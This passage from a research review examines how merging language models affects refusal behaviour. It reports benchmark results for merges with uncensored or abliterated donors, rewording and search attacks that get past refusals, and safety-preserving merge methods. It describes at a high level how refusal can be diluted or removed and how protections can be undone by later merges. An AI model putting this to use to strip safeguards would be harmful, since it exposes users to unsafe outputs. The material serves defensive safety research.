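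Using a single donor also limits the comparison of merging methods. The four methods gave attack success rates within 0.035 of one another, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the task vector, not the merging algorithm. But with one donor, a weighted average and task arithmetic are the same sum, and TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve. The averaging and task-arithmetic results still differ by up to 0.026, which gives an idea of the noise in the test.

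The table shows the attack success rate on the fixed requests, averaged over the four methods.

| Chat model and donor | Unmerged | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Qwen, uncensored | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Llama, mathematics | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
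| Llama, uncensored | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, uncensored | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

On Qwen and Llama, the mathematics merges scored as safer than the unmerged chat model at every mixing weight. Ma and colleagues don't believe that the mathematics made the models safer, and attribute most of the apparent gain to the two classifiers that judged the answers. Some of the 400 requests ask for copyrighted text. The benchmark's official check for these requests counts only verbatim copying, but the classifiers judged the answers as they would any others. In a sample of 50 requests, 13 of them about copyright, the classifiers flagged 21% of the copyright answers and the official check flagged none. Even so, adding mathematics to these two models did not raise the attack success rate.

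The uncensored donor raised the rate steadily, to 0.61 on Qwen and 0.54 on Llama at λ = 1. At λ = 0.6 the Qwen merge still solved 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, as many as the unmerged model, so the rise can't be explained by a merge so damaged that it answered at random. At λ = 0.2 the rate rose by only 0.06 on Qwen and 0.02 on Llama, and the increase on Llama is within the noise.

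Mistral, which complied with almost half of the requests before any merging, became less safe with either donor. Mathematics training did as much damage as deliberately removing refusal. Ma and colleagues infer that a strongly aligned model tolerates a harmless merge, while almost any merge makes a weakly aligned one less safe. One weakly aligned model is little evidence for a general rule. The mathematics donor had a rate of 0.65 on its own (last column), so the damage came from the fine-tuning itself. Merging at λ = 0.4 passed on about four-fifths of that increase, so halving the weight changes from fine-tuning may reduce a harmful side effect by much less than half.

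Capability-focused donors differ in their effect on refusal. Ma and colleagues trained a code adapter on Qwen, and merging it at λ = 0.6 raised the rate from 0.20 to 0.24. An adapter trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers with no harmful purpose, raised it to 0.28. These increases are small compared with the increase from an uncensored donor, but someone merging such a model would have no reason to expect them.

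A donor's label is also a poor guide to how readily it complies with harmful requests. Ma and colleagues tested six public versions of Qwen published as uncensored or abliterated. Unmerged, they complied with between 21% and 68% of the harmful requests, and the least compliant was hardly less safe than the original. Two of the more compliant versions, each merged at λ = 0.6, produced models that complied with 47% and 62%.

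### What fixed prompts miss

A fixed prompt tests whether a model refuses one wording of a request, but an attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to work. Adaptive attacks automate this by changing the request until the model complies or the attack reaches a set limit. A model whose refusal depends on the first few words of its answer can pass the fixed test and still comply with another wording.

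Ma and colleagues therefore attacked a selection of their merges. One attack was the automated search from the first section, run on the same sample of 50 requests. The Qwen mathematics merges had compliance rates of 0.10 to 0.24 on fixed prompts and 0.28 to 0.38 under this attack. At λ = 0.6, the attack changed eight of the 50 responses from refusal to compliance and none from compliance to refusal. The Llama mathematics merges looked equally safe on fixed prompts, but their rate under attack never rose above 0.12. A search five times as long left the Llama rate at 0.12 and raised the Qwen rate to 0.40.

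A second attack tried a short list of ready-made rewordings of each request. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't strictly adaptive, because the list doesn't change in response to the model. It was still the stronger attack, with rates of 0.66 to 0.76 on the Qwen mathematics merges and 0.22 to 0.24 on the Llama ones. Ma and colleagues then used it on three more chat models. The table compares four unmerged models with their mathematics merges at λ = 0.6.

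| Chat model | Fixed prompts, unmerged | Fixed prompts, merged | Rewordings, unmerged | Rewordings, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Gemma was the safest of the four on fixed prompts but one of the easiest to get past with rewording. Phi-4-mini had a middling compliance rate on fixed prompts, and it barely changed under attack. A low compliance rate on fixed prompts was therefore weak evidence of resistance. A high rate was more informative, since Mistral complied with about half of the requests or more in both kinds of test.

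Ma and colleagues had suspected that merging weakens a model's deeper resistance but leaves its superficial refusal in place. The table gives this little support, because in most cases the merged model was about as easy to attack as the chat model it came from. Gemma and the smaller Qwen model were already fragile and remained so after merging. To tell whether a merge caused a weakness, a developer therefore has to run the same attack test on the merged model and the original chat model.

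Qwen2.5-14B is the exception, because its mathematics merge did worse than the unmerged model on both tests. The difference under rewording was eight requests out of 50, which could be chance. On fixed prompts, the rate rose from 0.08 to 0.14, or about 24 more requests out of 400, which is harder to dismiss as chance. This increase also conflicts with the rule that strongly aligned models tolerate a harmless merge, because the unmerged model had one of the lowest rates in the study.

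The attack results warrant some caution. Ma and colleagues had planned to make the gap between fixed prompts and attacks their main finding only if it averaged more than 15 percentage points across the models. The gap was about 20 points on Qwen but close to zero on Llama and Mistral, so they instead reported that one measure doesn't predict the other, and they disclosed the change. The attack samples are also small, so a rate of 0.28 on 50 requests has a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.42. The search attack performed unevenly across model families and hardly worked on Gemma, even though rewording the requests easily got past Gemma's refusals. The researchers also couldn't explain why some chat models are fragile, because none of the weight properties they measured separated the fragile models from the robust ones.

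A refusal rate also doesn't capture answers that fall between refusal and compliance, so a developer who counts only clear failures would miss them. *AlignMerge* (2025) gives examples in which an ordinary merge of a safety-trained model with a more general one produced a borderline answer to a harmful request. A toxicity classifier often rated such answers acceptable, although other measures showed that the merged model had drifted from its safety-trained parent.

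### Merging a chat model back towards its base

Developers sometimes merge a chat model with the pretrained base model it came from. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this to correct overconfidence. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, and they found that chat training badly damages calibration. It raised Gemma-3-12B's calibration error from 0.02 to 0.53 on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge. An equal merge of the two versions had an error of 0.27 and answered 44% of the questions correctly, compared with 42% for the base model and 40% for the chat model. Hu and colleagues suggest an equal mix as a simple default.

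The pretrained base has had no refusal training, so merging it with the chat model dilutes whatever the chat model learned about safety. A sweep of nine mixing weights for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B measured the size of this effect. Higher scores are safer on ToxiGen, which tests for toxic language, and lower scores are safer on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. The table shows part of the sweep, along with Gemma's score on IFEval, which measures instruction following.

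| Chat model's share | IFEval, Gemma | ToxiGen, Gemma | WMDP, Gemma | ToxiGen, Qwen | WMDP, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained base) | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (chat model) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Hu and colleagues call the base model the "Safety Floor" and argue that any merge of the two is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". They add that merging brings no new risk because the base is already public. Their own figures contradict the first claim. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on ToxiGen, between 57.8 and 59.3 against 60.3. All nine Gemma merges scored above the base on WMDP, between 57.2 and 58.8 against 56.2, and so did six of the nine Qwen merges. These differences are at most 2.6 points,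 and the merges in a sweep are too similar for nine results to count as nine independent tests. Some of the gaps may be noise, but the figures give no sign that the base model sets a minimum level of safety for its merges.

The argument would be weak even if every merge had scored at least as well as the base, because the danger of a model's answer depends on its ability to carry out the request as well as its willingness. A pretrained base model continues text and often fails to do what a user asks, which makes it less useful for harmful requests too. At a chat share of 0.9, the Gemma merge followed instructions almost as well as the chat model but had lost about two-thirds of the ToxiGen improvement from chat training. It therefore had most of the chat model's usefulness and much of the base's weakness on this test, a combination neither parent has.

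The public availability of the base matters for deliberate misuse, because anyone who can download both models can merge them. It matters less to a developer who would otherwise give users the chat model, because every merge in the sweep did much worse than the chat model on ToxiGen. At the recommended equal mix, Gemma's score was within a tenth of a point of the base's. The researchers warn that anyone using the technique needs to test the merged model's safety thoroughly.

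The sudden fall between shares of 1 and 0.9 is odd. Moving Gemma a tenth of the way back to the base model lowered its ToxiGen score by 28 points but its IFEval score by less than one. Its calibration error on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, also changed by 0.13 in that step, compared with about 0.05 in the other steps. Either a real threshold in the models or a difference in how the researchers ran the finished chat models and the merges could produce this pattern. If the researchers ran them differently, a light merge reduces safety less than the table suggests.

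The sweep didn't measure how many harmful requests the merged models would refuse. WMDP measures what a model knows, and a model can know a hazardous fact but refuse to share it. ToxiGen comes closer to testing refusal, but its score didn't change between the Gemma base and a chat share of 0.3, which suggests it can't detect small changes in that range.

### Why one parent can spoil a merge or fade out of it

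The 2024 finding that "one bad model spoils the bunch" is compatible with Zhou and Rodolà's result that a behaviour held by one parent almost vanished in an equal merge. They seem to conflict until we account for the parents' histories and the arithmetic. Let P be a pretrained base model, s the weight changes from chat training (including refusal), m the changes from mathematics training, and u the changes that remove refusal. The chat model is P + s. The table shows what the child contains, with task vectors measured from the parents' closest common ancestor.

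| The chat model's partner | Equal average | Task vectors added at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model fine-tuned from the chat model | P + s + ½m | P + s + m |
| Mathematics model fine-tuned from the pretrained base | P + ½s + ½m | P + s + m |
| Uncensored version of the chat model | P + s + ½u | P + s + u |

When both parents descend from the chat model, they share its refusal training, and averaging keeps s in full. This fits Zhou and Rodolà's finding that a behaviour survives when both parents have it. Refusal then fails only if m interferes with it. In SkillSafe-Bench, where both parents descend from the chat model, the mathematics merges on Llama and the smaller Qwen kept their refusals, but those on Mistral lost some.

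If the mathematics model was fine-tuned from the pretrained base, averaging it with the chat model adds ½(m − s) to the chat model. This removes half of the chat training, s, even if nobody trained the mathematics model to do anything harmful. Song and Zheng warn that subtracting all of a model's safety training can produce an unaligned version of it. The Gemma and Qwen sweep is the simplest case of this subtraction, with m equal to zero. A developer who instead adds both task vectors to the pretrained base keeps s at full strength, although the two sets of changes can still interfere.

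For the same reason, merging can restore refusals. When a fine-tuned model has lost some of its refusals, averaging it with the chat model it was fine-tuned from moves the child back towards refusal. In the sweep, the earlier model used in the merge was the pretrained base, and averaging moved the child away from refusal.

An uncensored parent has the chat model's refusal training plus a change that cancels it. Averaging weakens that change, and SkillSafe-Bench shows how quickly. The percentages below show how much of the uncensored parent's extra compliance, meaning its compliance rate minus the chat model's, remained in the merges.

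| Uncensored donor's share | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 32% | 67% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 20% | 36% | 59% |

Compliance therefore faded as the compliant model's share of the merge fell, consistent with Zhou and Rodolà's dilution result, but it lasted longer than broad misalignment did. With the misaligned adapter at a 60% share, Zhou and Rodolà's merges kept 10% of the misalignment on a larger Qwen model and 5% on the same Llama model. Their partner adapter made changes as large as the misaligned adapter's, while in SkillSafe-Bench the rest of the mix was the unaltered chat model. The behaviours also differ, and removing refusal may need a smaller fraction of its weight change than a broad shift in character does.

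Averaging in more models dilutes the effect of an uncensored parent, but adding more task vectors does not. If a developer averages seven models that descend from the same chat model, one of them uncensored, the child contains u at one-seventh of its strength, or about 14%. At SkillSafe-Bench's lowest mixing weight, 0.2, the attack success rate rose by at most 0.06, so one uncensored model in such an average should do little damage unless the other six also interfere with refusal. Ma and colleagues did not test merges with several donors, however. If the developer instead adds all seven task vectors at full strength, the child contains the whole of u, so one uncensored model can weaken refusal however many safe models are in the mixture.

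Averaging has a corresponding risk when only a minority of the parent models refuse. If six parents are specialists built from the pretrained base and one is a chat model, the average keeps a seventh of s, even though the developer may have included the chat model to supply the refusals.

Published merges sometimes use settings outside the range that experiments cover. One recipe in Hugging Face's *Dare LLM Merges*, a collection of merged models, combines Mistral-7B-Instruct with six other models, including one for code, and sets "lambda" to 2.1. If that number multiplies each task vector, as λ does in task arithmetic, the merge adds every parent's changes at more than twice their original strength, including any that weaken refusal. Scaling changes that far can also ruin a model. When Hu and colleagues amplified chat training, the IFEval score fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2.0.

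The effect of a merge depends on more than the mixing weights, because one parent's changes can be much larger than another's, as the refusal model's were in Choudhary and colleagues' merges. But the size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect on refusal. Ma and colleagues compared two of the public uncensored Qwen models with the abliterated model they used as a reference. One had a change about as large as the reference model's and complied with 21% of harmful requests, nearly the same as the original Qwen. The other's change was only 12% as large, but it complied with 63%, and merging it at λ = 0.6 raised the chat model's compliance rate from 20% to 47%.

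## Merging methods designed to keep safety behaviour

Ordinary merging methods apply the same rule to every weight change, whether the change helps the model refuse harmful requests or do mathematics. Several newer methods are designed to preserve safety behaviour. Some replace or protect particular parts of the network, some restrict the directions in which a merge can move the weights, and others add safety data or an aligned model to the mixture. An aligned model is one trained to behave as its developer intends, which includes refusing harmful requests.

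### Replacing or separating parts of the network

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, start from a common accident, in which a developer fine-tunes a chat model on harmless material and it loses some of its refusals. Their method repairs the model one layer at a time:

1. Fine-tune the chat model on the task and store the result as a LoRA adapter.
2. Fine-tune a second adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Djuhera and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,500 examples and kept the safest result, which developers can reuse for other tasks.
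3. In each layer, subtract the weights of an unaligned model, such as the pretrained base, from those of the chat model. The difference, V, represents the effect of alignment training on that layer.
4. Score the task adapter's change to the layer, ΔW, by the cosine ρ = cos(ΔW, VVᵀΔW).
5. If ρ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, replace the change with a weighted average of the two adapters' changes. Leave the other layers alone.

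Multiplying ΔW by VVᵀ magnifies the parts of ΔW that lie along the directions in which alignment training changed the layer most. If ΔW points mostly in those directions, the multiplication barely turns it, and the score, which is the cosine between ΔW and VVᵀΔW, is close to 1. Djuhera and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a change is unrelated or opposed to the alignment direction. But reversing the sign of ΔW reverses both vectors and leaves their cosine the same, so a change that exactly undid the alignment training would get the same score as one that repeated it. The formula therefore suits accidental drift better than deliberate removal of refusals.

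The table shows results for two of the four chat models tested, after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. "Harmful" is the percentage of answers that the classifier Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe when the models were given the DirectHarm set of harmful requests.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 73.8 | 11.3 | 54.6 | 14.2 |
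| Fine-tuned | 78.2 | 28.3 | 77.0 | 22.1 |
| Fine-tuned with safety examples mixed in | 77.4 | 12.5 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuned, then merged with the chat model | 77.1 | 13.5 | 65.7 | 17.7 |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8 | 78.4 | 10.1 |

Across four models and two tasks, SafeMERGE's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below that of the plain fine-tuned model to 2.8 points above it, and harmful answers fell in all eight cases. In six of the eight, the repaired model was safer than the chat model had been before fine-tuning. The second adapter can improve on the chat model's safety because it adds new refusal training as well as preserving the old refusals.

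Choosing layers by direction worked much better than choosing them by how far the weights had moved. When layers were chosen by distance, the Llama model's GSM8K score fell to 42.1 and its rate of harmful answers fell only to 17.4%. Using TIES in the fifth step worked on Llama 2 for GSM8K but failed in most other cases.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, are a different group from the one that built SkillSafe-Bench. Their method works on individual weights, although they call them neurons, and it merges several finished models that share a pretrained base. The name stands for location, election and disjoint merging:

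1. Location. Using example questions and answers for each parent's task, multiply every weight by the slope of the loss at that weight. The size of the result estimates how much the errors would change without the weight. Do this in the fine-tuned parent and in the base model.
2. Election. For each parent, select the positions that rank near the top in both models.
3. Disjoint merging. Discard any position that more than one parent has selected, then add the remaining changes to the base.

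In the four-weight example from the first section, suppose LED-Merging selects weights 1 and 2 for the mathematics parent and weights 2 and 3 for the chat parent. The child's changes are then +0.9, 0, +0.8 and 0. LED-Merging returns the second weight to its base value because it was selected for both parents, whereas TIES used the mathematics parent's change.

The table shows merges of a chat model with a mathematics model in three model families. The harmful column gives the attack success rate on HarmBench as a percentage.

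| | Llama-3-8B, harmful | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, harmful | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Llama-2-13B, harmful | Llama-2-13B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat parent | 21.5 | 81.1 | 54.8 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 52.2 |
| Mathematics parent | 42.0 | 79.0 | 46.0 | 75.4 | 45.8 | 64.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 26.5 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 60.9 | 31.8 | 61.9 |
| TIES | 35.8 | 55.4 | 62.0 | 59.2 | 39.5 | 65.6 |
| LED-Merging | 21.0 | 49.9 | 16.0 | 50.3 | 13.8 | 44.0 |

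LED-Merging produced the safest merged model in every family, but also the worst at mathematics. None of its three children did meaningfully better on GSM8K than the chat parent, so merging brought no real gain in this skill. Ma, Liu and colleagues claim to preserve 95% of useful performance, and their example is a GSM8K score of 52.39% from a merge that also included a code model. That is about two-thirds of the score of either the chat parent or the mathematics parent. Coding ability survived better when they merged the Llama chat model with a code model. The child solved 47.2% of one set of programming problems, compared with 33.6% for the code parent, and its attack success rate was 14.8%.

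The third step produces most of the safety gain and most of the loss in capability. On Mistral, the same merge without that step scored 72.9% on GSM8K, close to the mathematics parent's score, and had an attack success rate of 63%. With the step, it scored 50.3% and had an attack success rate of 16%. Ma, Liu and colleagues attribute this to a large overlap between the weights that matter most for safety and those that matter most for mathematics or code, especially in the attention layers.

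### Restricting the direction of the change

*Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) presents AlignMerge, which starts from an instruction-tuned model and searches for the change δ to its weights that minimises the sum of three penalties.

The first penalty grows with the distance between the merged model and its parents, which include specialist models and a model with extra safety training. It measures distance using Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's word probabilities change when its weights change slightly. The second penalizes weight changes in the directions that most affect the model's answers to safety prompts. The third applies only when an alignment score falls below a set level. If the starting model scores 0.90 and the developer requires 95% of that, the level is 0.855.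 A merged model that scores 0.87 gets no penalty, and one that scores 0.84 gets a penalty of (0.855 − 0.84)², or 0.000225, before weighting.

Roy and colleagues show that without the second and third penalties, the best solution is an ordinary weighted average of the parents' changes. Any protection beyond the choice of mixing weights therefore has to come from these two safety penalties. For example, if a parent's change in one direction is a and the child's is δ, the first penalty might be (δ − a)² and the second 4δ². Their sum is smallest at δ = a/5, so the child receives a fifth of the parent's change. In a direction that doesn't affect safety, the child receives the whole change.

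On Llama-3-8B, 22.7% of answers were toxic after merging by plain averaging and 8.3% after merging with AlignMerge, compared with 6.1% for the safety-trained parent. AlignMerge scored 79.6 on reasoning, while the two specialists scored 79.1 and 80.3 and the safety-trained parent scored 69.2. Results averaged over four other model families were similar. Removing either of AlignMerge's safety penalties raised its share of toxic answers to about 14%.

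The alignment score measures how cleanly the model's internal signals separate safe from unsafe material. AlignMerge optimises this score, so a high value after merging is weak evidence of safety. Toxicity is better evidence because AlignMerge does not optimise it directly, but a low toxicity rate does not show that the model refuses harmful requests. Roy and colleagues state that their approximation holds only near the starting model and covers only the kinds of harm in their safety prompts.

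SubSafe-Merge, by Ma, Shi and colleagues, the team behind SkillSafe-Bench, needs no safety examples. It takes an abliterated copy of the chat model and subtracts its weights from the original's. In each layer, it then finds the few directions that account for most of the difference, which together form the safety subspace. Before merging, it removes the part of each donor's task vector that lies in this subspace:

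merged weights = chat model + λ · (the part of the task vector outside the safety subspace)

To check that the subspace concerns refusal, the researchers removed its main direction from the unmerged Qwen model's weights. The attack success rate rose from 0.20 to 0.64, while scores on GSM8K and MMLU fell by 0.01 each. Task vectors for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law had about 0.1% of their squared length in the subspace, so the method barely changes them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ma, Liu and colleagues' finding of overlap, because two skills can depend on the same weights while training moves those weights in different directions.

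The main test merged the abliterated model at λ = 0.6. The table gives attack success rates on the 400 fixed requests and on 50 requests under the automated search attack from the previous section.

| | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, search | Llama, fixed | Llama, search | Mistral, fixed | Mistral, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Plain merge | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
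| SubSafe-Merge | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Refusal of fixed requests returned to the chat model's level in all three families, and GSM8K scores stayed within 0.02 of the plain merge. This was an easy test because the donor was the model that defined the subspace, and over 99% of the squared length of its task vector lay inside that subspace. Removing that part left almost nothing to merge, so the child was nearly the original chat model. The donor also had no new skill that the method could have lost. A harder test would use a donor that learned mathematics and lost its refusals through changes to the same weights.

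Ma, Shi and colleagues are open about what the method can't repair:

- A chat model that was already easy to attack stays that way. On Mistral, the search attack still succeeded on 0.66 of requests.
- Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal from outside the subspace. Merging the adapter trained on Alpaca gave a rate of 0.28 without the method and 0.29 with it.
- Further training can remove refusals without leaving a trace in the subspace. A donor uncensored in this way had an overlap of 0.001, and its merge had a rate of 0.47 without the method and 0.45 with it.
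- Abliterated models made by a different recipe may overlap only partly, and then the repair is partial too. Overlap also barely predicts how dangerous such a model is.

SafeMERGE intervenes when a change lies too far outside the directions of alignment training, while SubSafe-Merge takes the opposite approach and removes whatever lies inside the refusal directions. Because SubSafe-Merge ignores the sign of the change, it would remove a donor's improvements to refusal along with any damage.

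### Adding alignment as an ingredient

Hammoud and colleagues' 2024 method leaves the parents' changes intact and uses artificial safety examples to choose how much of each to include. Roy and colleagues describe it as a search for the mixing weights that best reproduce the desired answers to harmful prompts, with a penalty on large changes. When they compared merging methods on Llama-3-8B, 10.5% of this method's answers were toxic, less than half the rate of a plain average, and its reasoning score was 0.4 points lower.

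A search over mixing weights can give an unsafe parent less weight but can't separate that parent's skill from its unsafe behaviour. At least one parent also has to refuse harmful requests well, since reweighting can't readily produce a behaviour that none of the parents has. Ma, Shi and colleagues add that the developer must repeat the search for every new merge.

In post-tuning merging, a simpler method, the developer fine-tunes a chat model and then averages the result with the original. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* tested this on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models fine-tuned for reasoning, medical advice, code and software tool use. The researchers tried mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose among them by task performance alone. In many cases, the merged models complied with harmful requests about as rarely as the original chat model while keeping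 or improving their new skill. On Llama-3-8B, merging also restored much of the instruction-following ability that fine-tuning had damaged. The benefit held across model sizes, and size did not predict how much safety a model lost in fine-tuning.

Djuhera and colleagues' results, in the first table of this section, suggest a larger loss of accuracy on some models. Merging the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with its chat model reduced harmful answers from 22.1% to 17.7%, but also lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77.0% to 65.7%.

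The same experiments compare merging with mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Mixing gave fewer harmful answers on DirectHarm than post-tuning merging in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. SafeMERGE did better than mixing in seven and equalled it in the eighth. Since SafeMERGE and mixing both use safety examples and post-tuning merging does not, the extra examples may matter more than the choice between training and merging. In 2025, Yang and colleagues compared mixing data and merging models more broadly, and reported that their own merging method balanced helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness somewhat better than mixing did. In both comparisons, the best results came from the researchers' own method.

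### What each method needs

The table lists the models and tests behind each method, along with what a developer must already have and trust.

| Method | Models tested | Harmful requests in the tests | Safe reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMERGE | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Fixed | Chat model, its unaligned version and a safety-trained adapter |
| LED-Merging | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B | Fixed | A safety-aligned parent and example data |
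| AlignMerge | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2, Phi-3.5, Gemma 2 | A fixed collection, including known jailbreaks | Instruction-tuned model, safety-trained model and safety prompts |
| SubSafe-Merge | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | Fixed and adaptive | Chat model and an abliterated copy of it |
| Mixing weights chosen with safety data | The AlignMerge models, in Roy and colleagues' comparison | A fixed collection, including known jailbreaks | Safety examples and a parent that refuses |
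| Post-tuning merging | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Qwen 2.5 (1.5B to 7B) | Fixed | The chat model before fine-tuning |

Of these methods, only SubSafe-Merge has results against attacks that adapt to the model. The previous section showed that tests with fixed prompts reveal little about such attacks. Its apparent improvement over the unmerged chat model under the search attack is only six requests out of 50 on Qwen and three on Llama. Ma, Shi and colleagues mention one other method with results against adaptive attacks, EnchTable, but it is a defence for fine-tuned models, not a general merging method.

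Two published comparisons do not show how SafeMERGE performs as designed. Djuhera and colleagues designed it to blend a layer's task change with the safe change when the task change lies outside the alignment directions. Roy and colleagues instead describe it as keeping one change or the other in each layer, depending on how similar the two are. Ma, Shi and colleagues tested a version that sets a layer's change to zero if it lies inside their safety subspace, and that version matched SubSafe-Merge on fixed prompts and capability.

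### Whether protection survives the next merge

A developer can merge a model with one of these methods and publish it on the Hub, where anyone can merge it again with an ordinary method. Roy and colleagues argue that AlignMerge's protection carries over from one merge to the next, because each merge must satisfy the same limits relative to the same starting model. This argument applies only if every later developer also uses AlignMerge. Roy and colleagues leave long merge histories to future work, and the main experiments on the other methods stop after one merge.

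The arithmetic of merging suggests that an ordinary later merge would undo much of the protection. SubSafe-Merge brought the Qwen merge back very close to the original chat model. If a second developer then added the same abliterated donor at λ = 0.6 by plain task arithmetic, the attack success rate should rise to about 0.46, the rate in the plain merge. With LED-Merging, a later developer who added the mathematics parent's complete task vector would restore the changes that the method had discarded. When the Mistral merge was made without discarding those changes, the attack success rate was 63%, which suggests what could follow.

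The loss would be more gradual with SafeMERGE. Only the repaired model contains the safe adapter's contribution, so an equal average with an unrepaired relative would keep half of it. The average would also halve the weight changes from the chat model's own refusal training if the relative descends directly from the pretrained base rather than from the chat model, as in the merges of the previous section.

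A protective merging method acts only on the merge in which it is used. The merged model inherits the result, but its weights contain no mechanism for screening later donors. Bacteria, by contrast, carry the genes for enzymes that cut up foreign DNA, so their daughter cells inherit the defence itself and can use it against foreign DNA they meet later.

Some defences come closer to being inherited. Djuhera and colleagues list several, including Vaccine and TAR, that alter a model before release so that later fine-tuning is less likely to remove its alignment. But merging adds weight changes that another developer has already obtained by training a different copy of the model, so a defence that makes harmful training harder may do little against a merge.

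## Whether merging turns model family trees into networks

How far a loss of refusal can spread through repeated merging depends on how the models on the Hub are connected. If every model had one parent, a behaviour could pass only down its own branch, but merging lets it cross between branches. Several surveys of the Hub's ancestry records show how common such crossings are and, less clearly, which families they connect.

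### Trees, networks and extra links

A family history can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each parent model to its child. A model can't be its own ancestor, so a correct record is always a directed acyclic graph, in which no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, checked more than 400,000 recorded relationships and found that the parent had the earlier upload date in 99.73% of them.

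A tree is a directed acyclic graph with one root model, in which every other model has exactly one parent. A reticulation is a point where two or more ancestral lines join. Biologists call a history with such points a phylogenetic network, and they use these networks to describe hybrid plants and bacteria that have exchanged genes. A single merged model with two parents turns a family tree into a network, so measuring how far a history departs from a tree is more informative than applying the strict definition.

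Counting links gives such a measure. In a tree, every model except the root has one incoming link, so there is one link fewer than there are models. A record usually contains many unconnected families, called components, and each has its own root. If all of them are trees, the number of links equals the number of models minus the number of components. Any links beyond that number are extra:

extra links = links − models + components

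IBM's Granite 3.1 family, which Laufer and colleagues use as an example, has a base model and 146 derivatives, or 147 models in total. As a tree it has 146 links, so the count is 146 − 147 + 1 = 0. The table shows the same calculation for four smaller families.

| Family | Models | Links | Components | Extra links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A base, two fine-tunes and a quantized copy of one of them | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
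| The same family after a developer merges the two fine-tunes | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Two bases, a fine-tune of each, and a merge of the two fine-tunes | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A base, its fine-tune, and an average of the two | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The merge within one family adds one model and two links, so the count rises by one. A merge between two separate families adds the same number of each but also joins two components into one, so the count stays at zero. Replacing the number of components with the number of models that have no parent includes such merges, and gives 4 − 5 + 2 = 1 for the two-base family. Averaging a fine-tuned model with its own base adds an extra link, which raises the count even though no separate lineages have joined.

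Gaps in the record can also hide a merge. If the base in the second row were missing, the other four models would have three links and the count would fall to zero, although the merged model would still have two parents. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of 33,870 source models had disappeared from the Hub, including a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that 3,038 references still pointed to. They restored that model to their graph by hand.

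### How common merges are

Laufer and colleagues found that merges are much rarer than other kinds of derivation. They left merges out of their comparison of relatives so that every model would have at most one parent. When they measured the depth of families, some of which reach nearly 40 generations, they kept only the first parent listed for each merged model. Both choices force every family into a tree, so these analyses can't show how tree-like the Hub is.

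The "genes" in that comparison were labels in each model's public record, not learned behaviour, so the researchers' "mutations" are changes of label. A child's licence differed from its parent's in about 15% of 320,065 cases, and its task label differed in 23%. Merging would distort such figures. Each model has one licence, so a merged model whose parents have different licences must differ from at least one of them, and the comparison would count this unavoidable difference as a mutation.

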